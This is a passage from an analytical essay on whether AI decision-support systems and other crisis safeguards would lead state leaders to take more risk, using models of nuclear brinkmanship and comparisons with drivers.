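US officials reply that their operations are lawful and that unsafe Chinese flying and sailing cause the danger. According to Crisis Group, Washington wants safer encounters so that its forces can work in a more predictable environment. This partly supports Beijing's point, because a more predictable environment makes it easier for those forces to stay. But staying is not the same as taking more risk. A driver who gets better brakes and keeps the same speed hasn't compensated, even if a neighbour had hoped the driver would give up driving because of the old brakes.

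Campbell argues that the United States should keep pressing for reliable channels before an emergency, even though its efforts may fail. The Soviet Union agreed to strong military contacts only after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides, and Campbell doesn't want another such crisis to be necessary. Some Chinese strategists seem to have drawn the opposite lesson. Sun writes that a growing number think China and the United States must come to the brink of war before they can negotiate how to live together.

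Other Americans are more sceptical of hotlines, though for different reasons than Beijing's. In their Pacific Forum article, Lyle Morris and Kyle Marcrum warn that another hotline would give false hope, because China uses such channels to stall and to signal its determination. They think Washington should plan its own decisions better and treat crisis communication as part of deterrence. If they are right, the danger is overtrust, with American leaders entering a crisis believing that a call will settle it.

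Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, has publicly urged China to accept American proposals for guardrails. An Australian commentary from April 2023, Asia Society's *Beijing’s rejection of “guardrails” in relations with the United States*, acknowledges that Beijing fears they would legitimise American behaviour it considers provocative. It argues that guardrails would make Australia and the rest of the world safer and that Washington is not the main obstacle, so Australia should keep pressing China, perhaps together with Japan and India. This is a reasonable case for wanting guardrails, but it assumes they would reduce the danger and doesn't address whether the United States would respond by taking more risk.

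### A freer hand where leaders feel in control

Some American analysts worry that guardrails would embolden China instead. In 2020 a Hong Kong newspaper reported that Beijing had told its officers not to fire the first shot in a crisis with the United States. *Thinking Strategically About Sino-American Crisis Management Mechanisms* (Stokes and Cooper, 2020) suggests that, if the report is true, Chinese leaders feared they could not control a fight with American forces. The paper argues that Beijing gives its forces more freedom to act against weaker neighbours because it believes it can raise or lower the tension as it likes. Beijing has also avoided crisis-management agreements with nearly all of those neighbours, and has resisted applying its agreements with the United States to its coast guard.

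Stokes and Cooper conclude that if Beijing became more confident that the US military would not escalate, it might take more risks just short of open war. They think Washington should keep existing channels open but seek new ones only where these would restrain China, and should perhaps insist first on agreements that include China's neighbours. Beijing also thinks a safeguard could embolden one side, but disagrees with Stokes and Cooper about which side that would be.

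Stokes and Cooper claim that Chinese leaders act more boldly towards weaker neighbours because they believe they can keep a confrontation with them under control. Of all the evidence from earlier safeguards, this claim is the closest to the worry about AI. If it is right, an AI system that gave Chinese leaders the same confidence against the United States might make them bolder there too. But a weaker neighbour can also do China less harm, so Beijing would have reason to be bolder towards it even if a clash were just as hard to control. Stokes and Cooper infer the motive from the pattern of China's behaviour and from one newspaper report, and neither shows whether leaders were confident of controlling a fight or of winning it.

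## What do models of crisis bargaining predict?

For a driver, danger is an unwanted side effect of going faster. In a confrontation between nuclear powers, each side can use danger to put pressure on the other. The economist Thomas Schelling developed this idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), and most models of nuclear crises build on it.

Schelling began with the problem that some threats are hard to believe. Reiter (2025) explains in the introduction to *Untied Hands* that a state threatening nuclear war to protect a distant ally is threatening suicide, so its rival may expect it to abandon the ally instead. But the state can still do something that might get out of hand, such as moving its forces close to the rival's, where a nervous officer might misread an order and start a war that neither government chose. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019) write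 in *We Haven't Got But One More Day* that such brinkmanship works only if the risk is high enough to deter the adversary but low enough for the state to accept.

Better brakes may tempt a driver to speed up. An AI system that makes each day of a crisis safer may tempt a state in the same way, but it also reduces the state's pressure on its rival. To restore that pressure, the state has to hold out longer or push harder.

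### How long would a state hold on?

The state in the earlier example values prevailing at 10, backing down at 0 and war at −90, so it accepts a total risk of war of at most 10%.

If each round of the crisis carries a 2% chance of war, the state can go five rounds at a total risk of 9.6%. If an AI system cuts the risk to 1% a round, the state can go ten rounds at the same total risk. If it still stopped after five, the total would be 4.9%.

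If the AI has no effect on the risk but leaders believe it has lowered the risk to 1%, their ten rounds carry a true risk of 18.3%. By the state's own values, the plan is worth about −8, so the state would have done better to back down at the start.

The example simplifies by assuming that the rounds are equally dangerous, are independent of each other and do no harm apart from their risk, and that the rival will certainly give way at the end. The 10% limit also applies only to a plan made before the crisis begins. Once the state has survived five rounds, that risk is in the past, and another 2% would be well worth taking if leaders were sure the rival would yield after one more round. They could reason the same way after every round. The 10% is also only a maximum, and, as with missile defence, the risk the state actually runs depends on the rival.

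### Nalebuff's neutral escalation

The economist Barry Nalebuff (1986) modelled both sides of a conflict in *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence: The Neutrality of Escalation*. According to *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025), Nalebuff treated a conflict as a war of attrition, in which both sides stay in until one gives up.

The simplest game of this kind shows how escalation can be neutral. Suppose both states have the values above, and the chance of war per day is λ. A state that stays one more day loses 90λ on average. If the rival gives up with probability q that day, the state also gains 10q on average. The gain equals the loss when q is 9λ. If the rival is less likely than this to give up, the state should leave at once, and if the rival is more likely to, the state should stay. For each state to be unsure when the other will leave, both must therefore give up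 at a rate of 9λ.

Somebody therefore backs down at a rate of 18λ a day, and war breaks out at a rate of λ. The chance that the crisis ends in war is

λ / (λ + 18λ) = 1/19

or about 5%. The daily danger has cancelled out. At 2% a day the crisis lasts about two and a half days on average, and at 1% it lasts about five, but it is equally likely to end in war. A safeguard that halves the daily danger makes the crisis twice as long and no safer, which is an offset of 100%.

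Trammell's single decision-maker also reaches an offset of exactly 100%, but only if a quiet life is no better than disaster. Two rivals can reach it even though both would much rather back down than fight. Each state is in effect choosing how much total risk to run, and the number of days only measures that risk.

Neutrality depends on both states knowing the true danger. If both believe it is 1% a day when it is 2%, each gives up at the rate that suits a 1% danger, and the chance of war rises from 5% to 10%.

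The 100% offset also depends on waiting doing the states no harm beyond the risk of war. Suppose that each day of waiting lowers each state's payoff by 0.9, which is as bad as a 1% chance of war. States then give up sooner, and the chance of war is 3.6% when the daily danger is 2%. Halving the daily danger to 1% lowers the chance of war to 2.7%. It would have fallen to 1.8% if both states had kept giving up at the old rate, so the offset is about half. That seems closer to the truth than 100%, because in real crises fleets need fuel and governments have other things to do. An approaching election or winter could also end a crisis before the states had waited long enough to offset the reduction in danger.

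The game describes one crisis that has already begun, and it gives states no new reason to start others. Each state's expected payoff from the crisis is zero, the same as from backing down, no matter how dangerous each day is. Models like Nalebuff's therefore support the idea that states would push harder in each confrontation, but not that they would enter more of them.

### When force can win as well as frighten

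In real crises, sending more troops raises both the danger and a state's chance of winning. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015) models this trade-off, unlike a pure war of attrition, in which a state's moves change only the danger.

In the later model, as Schram describes it in the *Appendix For "Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance"* (2025), a challenger chooses how much force to use, which sets its chance of winning a conventional war. The defender then chooses how likely that war is to become nuclear. More force always means more nuclear risk. Powell found that challengers use less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side.

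The table uses invented numbers and treats the nuclear risks as fixed, whereas Powell lets the defender choose them. As before, the challenger values winning at 10 and nuclear war at −90. An AI system halves the nuclear risk at each level of force.

| Force used | Chance of winning | Nuclear risk before AI | Expected payoff | Nuclear risk with AI | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
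| Small | 30% | 1% | 2.1 | 0.5% | 2.5 |
| Large | 80% | 8% | 0.2 | 4% | 4.1 |

Before the AI, the challenger's best choice is a small force, and the nuclear risk is 1%. With the AI, its best choice is a large force, and the risk is 4%. If the challenger had kept to the small force, the AI would have lowered the risk to 0.5%. Switching to the large force adds 3.5 percentage points, seven times the 0.5 points the AI would have removed, so the offset is 700%. A challenger that already preferred the large force would have no bolder option to switch to, so it would keep the whole safety benefit.

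This is a version of the stability-instability paradox, in which a more stable nuclear balance makes it seem safer to fight with non-nuclear weapons. Powell's result is more specific than the usual statement, because it predicts that as the nuclear balance becomes safer, conflict at low levels of violence becomes less likely and conflict at high levels more likely. An observer who only counted incidents could think the two states were getting along better.

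Some strategists have wanted the danger for this reason. Trager (2024) recalls in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* that these strategists spoke of "coupling" a conventional war to a global nuclear war and avoided the word "destabilize".

The historical evidence for the paradox is unclear. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought a limited war at Kargil in 1999. Trager notes that the political scientists Paul Kapur and Sumit Ganguly disagreed over whether the tests had prompted such conflicts or the conflicts happened in spite of them. The Kargil war alone can't settle that, since the two countries had also fought before they had tested any weapons. Park, in *Nuclear Opportunism*, interprets conflicts of 2025 as cases in which nuclear deterrence limited how far the fighting could escalate and so left room for heavy conventional fighting.

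*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) offers a reason for the mixed evidence. It describes four models of a nuclear crisis, including brinkmanship and the stability-instability paradox, and argues that each fits different crises, so studies that pool all the crises can find that nuclear weapons have a large effect, a limited one or none. If so, the effect of a trusted AI system probably varies between crises too.

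An AI system might embolden leaders even if it didn't make nuclear war less likely in general. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a threat against a nuclear-armed rival works only if the challenger has a limited conventional option, one that can succeed without reaching the level of escalation the challenger wants to avoid. An AI system's estimates of what a rival would tolerate before escalating could make more options seem to meet this test, even if the estimates were wrong.

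Even a correct forecast could make a crisis more dangerous. In the brinkmanship model from Powell's earlier paper, *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, reducing misperception can destabilise a crisis. To illustrate, a state might have stayed out of a dispute because its rival might be very determined. If an AI system correctly reports that the rival is only moderately determined, the state may decide to press the rival, which may hold out for a while before giving in.

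### Contests of nerves and contests of capabilities

Kenkel and Schram (2024), in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, think that models like Nalebuff's leave out much of what states do in crises. They call those models contests of nerves, because the states in them compete only over who will accept more danger. Western governments have armed Ukraine to help it keep fighting, not in the hope that Russia will lose its nerve first, and they accepted some risk of a wider war in doing so. That makes them more like the driver who wants to arrive sooner.

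Kenkel and Schram call this kind of crisis a contest of capabilities. The actions take money or effort, and a more resolute state may need more or less of either than a less resolute one. North Korea, for example, may be willing to run nuclear risks but can't do much with sanctions or special forces.

In Kenkel and Schram's numerical examples, a challenger has moved against a territory worth 1. The defender can respond mildly, which keeps 40% of the value at a 5% risk of war, or strongly, which keeps 75% at a 20% risk. In the contest of nerves, war is worth −2 to a less resolute defender and −1 to a more resolute one, so the less resolute defender responds mildly and the more resolute one strongly. Kenkel and Schram prove that more resolute states take more risk in every contest of nerves, whatever the rules of the bargaining.

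In the contest of capabilities, responding also lowers the defender's payoff. A mild response lowers it by only 0.1 for the more resolute defender, but by 0.45 for the less resolute one. A strong response lowers it by 0.4 and 0.5, respectively. War is also less bad in this example, with payoffs of −0.1 and −0.3. The more resolute defender now responds mildly, because doing so lowers its payoff so little, and the less resolute one responds strongly.

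The next table shows what happens if an AI system halves the risk of each response and each defender then chooses its best response.

| Contest and defender | Risk before AI | Risk with AI, same response | Risk with AI, best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerves, less resolute | 5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Nerves, more resolute | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Capabilities, less resolute | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Capabilities, more resolute | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

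If the two kinds of defender are equally common, the average risk in the contest of nerves falls from 12.5% to 10%. It would have fallen to 6.25% if neither defender had changed their response. The offset is therefore 60%, all of it from the less resolute defender, who now responds strongly because doing so is less risky. In the contest of capabilities, nobody changes their response, so the offset is zero. The offsets depend on the numbers used, and Kenkel and Schram chose theirs to explain an idea, not to describe real states. But the comparison shows that a state may keep all of its extra safety if the risk of war was not what decided its response. In their general analysis, the direct costs matter most when a stronger response adds little danger.

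### Short wars and long ones

In Powell's model, more force always increases nuclear danger. Peter Schram's 2025 article in International Organization drops this assumption. Evenly matched armies tend to fight for longer, and a longer war gives radar systems more chances to fail and officers more chances to misread a map. More force can therefore reduce nuclear danger if it ends the war quickly.

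Let p be the defender's chance of winning the conventional war, and n the rate at which an ongoing war turns nuclear. The war ends conventionally at a rate of α / (p(1 − p)), where α is a constant. The chance that it ends in a nuclear exchange is

n / (n + α / (p(1 − p)))

If n is 0.04 and α is 0.1, an even fight has a 9% chance of turning nuclear. If the defender is strong enough to have a 90% chance of winning, the war ends sooner and that chance falls to 3.5%.

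Danger therefore gives a strong defender a reason to send even more force and finish quickly. Schram thinks this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956 so decisively, and why India acted as it did in Kashmir in 2019. The Soviet Union had another reason to be quick, though, since a long revolt could have spread to Hungary's neighbours. Powell's model, which generally predicts restraint, fits the Kargil war better than Schram's does.

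An AI system that halved n would cut the strong defender's risk from 3.5% to 1.8% if nothing else changed. But it would also weaken the defender's reason to finish the war quickly. If the defender sent so much less force that the fight became even, the risk would be 4.8%, higher than before the AI. Schram proves only that the defender would send less force, and only under certain conditions, so the real cut in force could be much smaller. A weak defender could instead send more force in a safer war, because danger gives it a reason to send less and lose quickly.

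Schram's argument depends on the assumption that a massive opening attack or rapid decisions would not themselves raise the nuclear risk. He leaves the possibility that they might for later research. This is an important gap when applying his model to AI, because military AI is largely meant to speed up decisions.

### Bracken's question

If danger restrains states, removing it might have a cost. Bracken (1988) put the question in the title of an article, *Do we really want to eliminate the chance of accidental war?*

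Schram's model allows a partial answer, because it gives the force a defender needs to deter an attack. The defender has to be strong enough to make attacking unattractive, and also strong enough to be willing to fight back. Call the value of the territory v, the running cost of fighting c and the cost of a nuclear exchange N, with the subscripts C for the challenger and D for the defender. The defender's chance of winning must then be at least as high as both of these:

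αv_C / (c_C + nN_C) and 1 − αv_D / (c_D + nN_D)

A lower n raises the first and reduces the second. A less dangerous war is more tempting to start, but the defender is also more willing to fight it. The table keeps α at 0.1 and uses a running cost of 1 and a nuclear cost of 60 for both sides.

| Value of the territory | Chance of winning needed when n is 0.04 | When n is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to both sides | 59% | 91% |
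| 10 to the challenger, 8 to the defender | 76% | 64% |

In the first row, the defender cares enough to fight, and nuclear danger was much of what deterred the challenger. Halving that danger means the defender needs a much stronger army. In the second row, the main problem is the defender's doubts about fighting, so a safer war makes deterrence easier. A country that has promised to defend a distant ally could be in this position. Whether accidental danger helps keep the peace therefore depends on which side it frightens more.

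If a safeguard removed *all* of the nuclear danger, states would fight more conventional wars, but none would turn nuclear, so the extra wars could not offset the safeguard. No AI system is likely to remove all of the danger, though, and in the war of attrition a very small danger is no better than a large one. If waiting itself does neither side any harm, the chance of war stays at 1/19 however small λ becomes, and falls to zero only when λ reaches zero.

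In a 1985 letter to the New York Review of Books, Bracken called the danger of accidental war minimal in peacetime but considerable once the United States and the Soviet Union had put their nuclear forces on alert in a crisis. He warned that people form their ideas about the danger in peacetime, and so become complacent about how well governments can control events. A false alarm in peacetime puts no pressure on anyone, so nothing is lost by preventing it. On Bracken's view, though, most of the danger arises in crises, when states can use it to put pressure on each other, so preventing it may remove some of that pressure.

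In a 1960 essay published by Air & Space Forces Magazine, Schelling argued that accidents lead to war only through the decisions they trigger, so governments should constrain those decisions as well as prevent accidents. By that standard, an AI system that gives a president an extra hour to think may do more good than one that removes a few false alarms.

### Do states gamble at all?

In every model of a crisis as a contest of nerves, states gamble with a danger they do not fully control. Dan Reiter, a political scientist at Emory University, argues that real states almost never do this. In his view, leaders will give up some credibility to keep the option of staying out of what he calls the wrong war. In his chapter on brinkmanship, Reiter finds that crises since 1945 have almost never escalated to war inadvertently, and that in the few that did, no state had deliberately created the risk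 to strengthen a threat.

Reiter applies this to the crises that Schelling used as examples. He argues that the Berlin and Cuban missile crises were much less dangerous than most people believe, and that brinkmanship was not what stopped China from invading Taiwan in 1954 or 1958. He makes the same case for 2025, pointing out that Iran attacked an American base that it knew had missile defences and left more vulnerable American warships alone.

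The American research institute CNAS (2024) agrees that truly inadvertent wars are rare. It notes that US officials did not retaliate when Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane over Cuba in 1962. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, quoted in RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5*, observed that the theory of inadvertent war rests to an extraordinary degree on one interpretation of a single episode, the crisis of July 1914.

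Dixit and his colleagues disagree sharply with Reiter about Cuba. They think both sides lost control of the risk, and in their model the chance of nuclear war rose as high as 60% during the thirteen days. That figure is hard to check because it depends on values they took from historical accounts of what each side wanted and feared. But Reiter's record can't rule out a smaller danger. If twenty crises had each carried a 2% chance of nuclear war, there would still have been a 67% chance that none of them led to one. His evidence is stronger for inadvertent wars of every kind, because many more crises could have led to those.

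States might also practise brinkmanship without giving up control. Pauly and McDermott, writing in International Security, argue that chance can exist alongside choice. Leaders differ in how well they tolerate risk and control their emotions, and a rival can't be sure what a frightened leader will choose. If so, an AI system that only prevented technical accidents would leave much of the danger and pressure in place.

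If Reiter is right, Nalebuff's result doesn't describe real governments, because they are not trying to keep the danger at a useful level. They would have no reason to prolong a crisis just because an AI system had made each day safer. Ordinary risk compensation would still be possible, because leaders who avoid a step for fear of losing control could take it if a system they trusted convinced them that it was now under control. Reiter expects states to refuse to let computers start a war, but they would probably welcome a system that advises leaders and leaves the choice to them.

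Reiter also describes an earlier safeguard of this sort. He thinks that better aerial reconnaissance and electronic communications made inadvertent escalation substantially less likely after 1945. If leaders had offset all of that added safety by acting more boldly, inadvertent wars should have been as common after 1945 as before, but he finds almost none. However, such wars were already rare before 1945, so their number could not have fallen much, and nuclear weapons, which arrived at the same time, gave leaders a separate reason to be careful.

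## Where does the comparison between drivers and state leaders fail?

Nearly all measurements of risk compensation come from drivers, cyclists and other people who mainly risk their own safety. Racing drivers are the most like leaders because they have rivals, but they still differ in important ways. Each difference matters here if it affects how much extra risk a leader would take *because of* a safeguard. A leader who was equally reckless before the safeguard is dangerous, but has not compensated for it.

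### Leaders have little to learn from

A driver brakes thousands of times a year and soon knows how well the brakes work, but a leader faces few crises. *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 2007) defines a situation as a crisis for a state when its top decision-makers see a threat to basic values, know they have limited time to respond and think they will probably have to fight. The International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16* lists 512 crises between 1918 and 2021. Counting each state once for every crisis it faced gives 1,131 cases, or about 11 a year. If there were about 100 states on average, a typical state faced a crisis about once every nine years. Great powers face many more, but few of those bring two nuclear powers close to war.

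A leader who gets through several crises without war learns almost nothing about how dangerous they were. Suppose a president has an AI system and thinks it equally likely that the system has cut the chance of war in each crisis from 2% to 1% or has left it at 2%. Five crises in a row would pass without war 95% of the time if the chance is 1%, and 90% of the time if it is 2%. After five crises without war, the president should therefore be only 51% sure that the system has helped. To be 90% sure, the president would need about 216 crises in a row without war.

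Drivers also can't learn from experience how likely they are to die in a crash, since most of them never have a fatal one. They learn how the brakes perform on ordinary days and assume the brakes will also work in an emergency. A leader could likewise see an AI system correctly predict which ships will leave port each week and assume it will also predict what a frightened rival will do, which is much harder.

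Officials also tend to be overconfident in their judgements. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners estimated how likely statements were to be true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that the officials thought had a 90% chance of being true were true only 58% of the time.

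These were quick answers to a survey, mostly about current facts, and officials may do better when they have time to analyse a real decision. Earlier research found that 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident. Another set, of 199 American judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons, was overconfident at first but improved over time. Two minutes of training made the surveyed officials significantly less overconfident, so the problem seems at least partly fixable.

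If leaders misjudge safeguards as badly as the officials misjudged those statements, they could lose much more of the safety benefit than they expect. Suppose a leader believes that an AI system cuts the danger of each confrontation by 90%, but it actually cuts it by 58%. If the leader then doubles the number of confrontations, they expect to lose 11% of the safety benefit but actually lose 72%.

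Some leaders may learn anyway. In *Leadership Experience and American Foreign Policy Crises* (2007), the political scientist Philip Potter (not the Potter who studied Formula One) found that the United States becomes significantly less likely to be involved in an international crisis as a president's administration gains experience. But rivals may test new presidents more often, which would produce the same pattern without any learning. Other research, using worldwide data, found that leaders' experience made no significant difference to militarised disputes, a related measure.

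Leaders also find it harder than drivers to learn from near misses. A driver who skids to a halt just short of a wall knows it was close. Chatham House (2022) notes that human judgement has often averted disaster in nuclear near misses, but that experts still dispute which incidents were close calls. The lessons one generation learns may not reach the next. *The unbearable lightness of luck* warns that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is dangerous, and that this matters more now that the last senior witness of the Cuban missile crisis has died.

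When feedback is poor, leaders' behaviour depends on how safe they think they are, which may have little to do with how safe they really are. This doesn't in itself make them bolder, because they may take no extra risk with a system that works as well as much more risk with one that doesn't. Given how overconfident the surveyed officials were, overtrust is probably the more common error.

### Leaders can escape the crash

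Reckless drivers risk being hurt in their own crashes, but leaders seldom fight in the wars they start. They are more likely to lose office. The British prime minister Anthony Eden resigned after the failed 1956 attempt to regain control of the Suez Canal. A confrontation can also help a leader. In June 1981, three weeks before an election, the Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin ordered an airstrike that destroyed an Iraqi nuclear facility. His party finished first by about 10,000 votes, though it is unclear whether the strike made the difference.

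Leaders who are safe from the fighting won't necessarily compensate more, because they may have taken the risk even without a safeguard, in which case they have less caution to give up. The president from the first example gains 3 units by sending warships through a strait. Suppose a war would do 100 units of harm to the country but only 40 to the president personally. A 5% chance of war is then an expected loss of only 2 units for the president, who sends the ships whether or not an AI system lowers the danger.

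A riskier step might offer the same gain with a 10% chance of war. The president's expected loss is then 4, so the president holds back. If an AI system cuts the chance of war to 4%, the president's expected loss falls to 1.6, and the step becomes worth taking for the president. But the country's expected loss is still 4, which is more than the 3 it stands to gain. Leaders who would bear little of the loss from a war may therefore compensate less on moderately dangerous steps and more on very dangerous ones, where compensating leaves their country worse off.

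Some safeguards protect people whom leaders do not consider. CSIS's article on nuclear strategy suggests that these can reduce harm without making leaders bolder, because they do not change the leaders' calculations. It gives the example of replacing very large warheads with smaller, more precise weapons, which would kill far fewer civilians. It also warns that war could become more likely if leaders expected their own attacks to cause less unintended harm.

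Leaders' fear of losing office can also limit compensation. An AI system that prevents accidental wars doesn't protect a president from voters who would punish a humiliating retreat, so the president still has a reason to avoid a crisis. But the same fear can lead leaders to take more risks. The political scientist Hein Goemans has argued that Germany's leaders fought on in the First World War partly because they expected even a modest defeat to bring down their regime, so they had little more to lose from a total one. Autocrats may also become bolder as their hold on power grows more secure, because a failed dispute then threatens them less.

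A leader who sends troops to a distant war is in little personal danger, but nuclear war removes much of this protection. During the Cuban missile crisis, and again in the years before the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, both the American and Soviet governments feared missiles that could reach their leaders with very little warning. Leaders who expect to be targets have a personal reason to be careful.

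### Rivals react

A rival state often tries to gain from a leader's safeguards, whereas other road users don't try to gain from a driver's. They may react to a car's better brakes, as when ABS stopped cars faster than the drivers behind them could stop, but the brakes don't make the road itself more dangerous.

In 1979, NATO offered to negotiate deep cuts in intermediate-range missiles and threatened to deploy its own if the talks failed. The Soviet and East German security services spent hundreds of millions trying to turn peace groups against NATO's position. CSIS's article argues that Soviet negotiators had a reason to delay because NATO might give up its missiles for nothing. The treaty came four years after NATO began its deployment, so NATO's offer may have prolonged the danger it was meant to reduce.

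A rival may also see a safeguard as a trick or a threat. The same article reports that the Soviet Union accelerated its biological weapons programme in response to the American push for a treaty banning such weapons. After the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences, Russia, China and North Korea raced to develop nuclear systems that could defeat those defences. They may have had other reasons too, but a defence that provokes a larger attack loses some of its value even if the defender never becomes bolder.

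If the rival copies the safeguard, both sides may compensate by acting more boldly. Suppose an AI system halves the danger of a dispute, and that this danger is proportional to each side's boldness. If only one side becomes 30% bolder, 30% of the safety gain is lost. If both do, the danger is 0.5 × 1.3 × 1.3, or about 85% of what it was, and 69% of the gain is lost. Measuring only one government's response would therefore miss more than half of the lost safety.

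Rivals can't react to a safeguard they don't know about, and a large bureaucracy may take years to react to one it knows about. A rival might also tamper with an AI system, for example by feeding it false data. That would make the system less safe, but leaders who suspected tampering would trust the system less and so compensate less. On balance, rivalry probably increases the offset, as it does in racing and in most of the bargaining models. The historical cases show that governments react to each other's safeguards, but not how much safety is lost as a result.

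### Leaders share the decision

A driver can speed up without asking anyone, while a leader usually needs advisers, commanders and sometimes a legislature to cooperate. This should limit risk compensation if these people judge the danger independently. Suppose that a president can send warships only if a defence secretary and a legislative leader also agree, and that each of the three has a 60% chance of being persuaded by an AI forecast. If they decide independently, all three agree 22% of the time. If they all rely on the same forecast and react to it in the same way, all three agree 60% of the time, so needing the other two to agree no longer restrains the president.

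Advisers can share other biases. *No Substitute for Experience* compares the American wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, which had the same enemy and many of the same senior officials, but presidents with very different levels of foreign policy experience. It argues that a leader's experience affects how well they monitor advisers, how much information those advisers gather, and how varied the advice is, and that George W. Bush's inexperience made his advisers' biases worse. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* adds that senior officials made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of the 2003 invasion and relied on an intuition that American forces could easily stabilise the country.

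Two wars are too few to settle the question, especially since the aim in 1991 was to drive Iraqi forces out of Kuwait and the aim in 2003 was to overthrow Iraq's government. But *No Substitute for Experience* also argues that experience affects how much leaders prefer policies that appear certain. If inexperienced leaders want certainty more, they might be the most attracted to a precise forecast from an AI system, even though they are the least able to question it.

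Discussion doesn't reliably correct such errors. Groups can silence people who disagree, or drift towards a more extreme view than most members held at the start. *Fortune Favours the Bold* says that biases such as overconfidence seem, if anything, stronger in groups, organisations and states than in individuals.

Unlike drivers, leaders also depend on subordinates whose actions they can't fully control. Pauly and McDermott treat this as one of three sources of danger in brinkmanship, along with accidents and leaders' limited control over their emotions. In 1962, for example, Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane over Cuba without Moscow's permission. An AI system could embolden a commander in the same position even if the leader stayed cautious.

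### Leaders are not average people

Seat belt laws apply to everyone who drives, from the timid to the reckless, but only unusual people become state leaders. Their backgrounds seem to affect how they use force. Between 1875 and 2004, the leaders most likely to start wars and militarised disputes were former rebels and those who had served in the military without seeing combat. Military service may make force seem like a normal tool, while combat shows people the harm it does. But different political systems select different kinds of leaders and allow them different amounts of freedom, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of background.

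Overconfidence may also spread because it is sometimes an advantage. *Fortune Favours the Bold* describes a computer model in which states decide whether to attack each other. Some judge their own strength correctly, while others overestimate or underestimate it. The overconfident states came to dominate because they attempted more conquests and joined attacks on weak states, while the others passed up wars they would probably have won. In the model, states benefit from conquest, so the result is weak evidence about a confrontation in which both sides could be destroyed.

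Experiments link confidence to aggression more directly. In wargames that Dominic Johnson and colleagues reported in 2006, players overestimated how well they would do, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) gave people hypothetical crises, including a hostage-taking and a coup. Those who were more confident that their policy would succeed tended to choose more aggressive policies. But they may have chosen the policy first and then convinced themselves that it would work. Confidence in winning is also different from confidence that a fight will stay small, and neither experiment gave participants a safeguard.

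The road evidence suggests that bold people compensate more. In the Israeli study, safety systems were linked to speeding tickets only among drivers who tended to commit traffic offences anyway. If leaders are bolder than average and want more than they can safely get, a safeguard should change their behaviour more than a typical motorist's.

### One disaster is enough

A government can judge a road safety measure by its average effect over millions of trips, counting the lives saved overall even if some drivers become reckless and die. This reasoning fails when a single loss could outweigh all the gains. An essay on AI in nuclear command, from a CSIS (2025) collection republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), argues that good average performance is not enough and that decision-makers need assurances about how a system behaves in the worst case.

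Engineers also cannot estimate the benefit of AI in a crisis in advance, as they can for airbags. Hellman says that in a nuclear power plant, they can usually calculate risk by treating each part, such as a cooling pump, as either working or broken. Crises vary in seriousness by degrees, so this method cannot be applied to them directly. As with partial automation, it is therefore impossible to calculate how much of the benefit riskier behavior would cancel.

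The size of the possible loss should make leaders less responsive to most safeguards. In the first example, cutting the chance of disaster from 5% to 2% was enough to make the president send the ships for a gain of 3. If the disaster would cost 1,000 units instead of 100, the same cut would not change the president's decision, because the president would send the ships only if the chance were below 0.3%. But if an AI system convinced the president that the chance was 0.2%, the president would send them. If the true chance were 2%, the president would be accepting an expected loss of 20 to gain 3.

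Real leaders seem to feel this fear, at least when disaster looks close. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American plane strayed into Soviet airspace and there were several false warnings of missiles. Pauly and McDermott write that events seemed to be slipping out of control, and that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was less willing than President Kennedy to tolerate the danger. Inadvertent wars have been rare since 1945, which is also consistent with leaders being careful, though they may partly have been lucky.

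However, the danger doesn't always look close. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* notes that during tensions between the United States and North Korea, some analysts called the escalating rhetoric disastrous while others thought the threat of war sounded scarier than it was. If experts can disagree this much during a crisis, a leader could believe that a dangerous step was safe, and an AI system could encourage that belief.

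The cautious choice is also harder to identify for a leader than for a driver. Slowing down nearly always makes a driver safer. But CSIS's article points out that if the United States had simply accepted Soviet missiles in Cuba and kept its own in Turkey, both countries would have continued to fear a sudden attack and faced a higher risk from false alarms. Suppose that forcing the missiles out carried a one-time 10% chance of war, and leaving them in place added a 1% chance every year. After 11 years, leaving them would have carried the greater total risk. Bolder action after a safeguard is introduced therefore does not always reduce safety.

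### Do the differences cancel out?

The table compares leaders with ordinary drivers and shows how each difference probably affects the share of a safeguard's benefit that is lost. No study has measured how much more risk a real leader took because of a safeguard, so all the evidence is indirect.

| Difference | Likely effect on the offset | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Few crises to learn from | Larger if leaders overtrust the system, smaller if they don't notice that it works | Moderate for officials' overconfidence, weak for its effect on compensation |
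| Leaders escape most physical harm | Unclear, but compensation may shift to more dangerous steps | Weak |
| Rivals react | Larger | Moderate, from models, racing and a few historical cases |
| Leaders share decisions | Smaller with independent checks, larger if advisers share a bias | Weak |
| Leaders are unusual people | Larger | Weak to moderate |
| One disaster could outweigh all gains | Smaller when leaders feel the danger | Moderate |

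These differences probably don't cancel out, and their net effect depends on how dangerous a step looks to the leader. When leaders see little chance of catastrophe, as with a routine patrol or a drone flight, fear does little to restrain them. Ambition and rivalry then matter more, and extra risk-taking is likely to offset more of a safeguard's benefit than the small share it offsets for seat belts. When a step obviously risks nuclear war, fear probably matters most, and a leader may not take that step even with a good safeguard.

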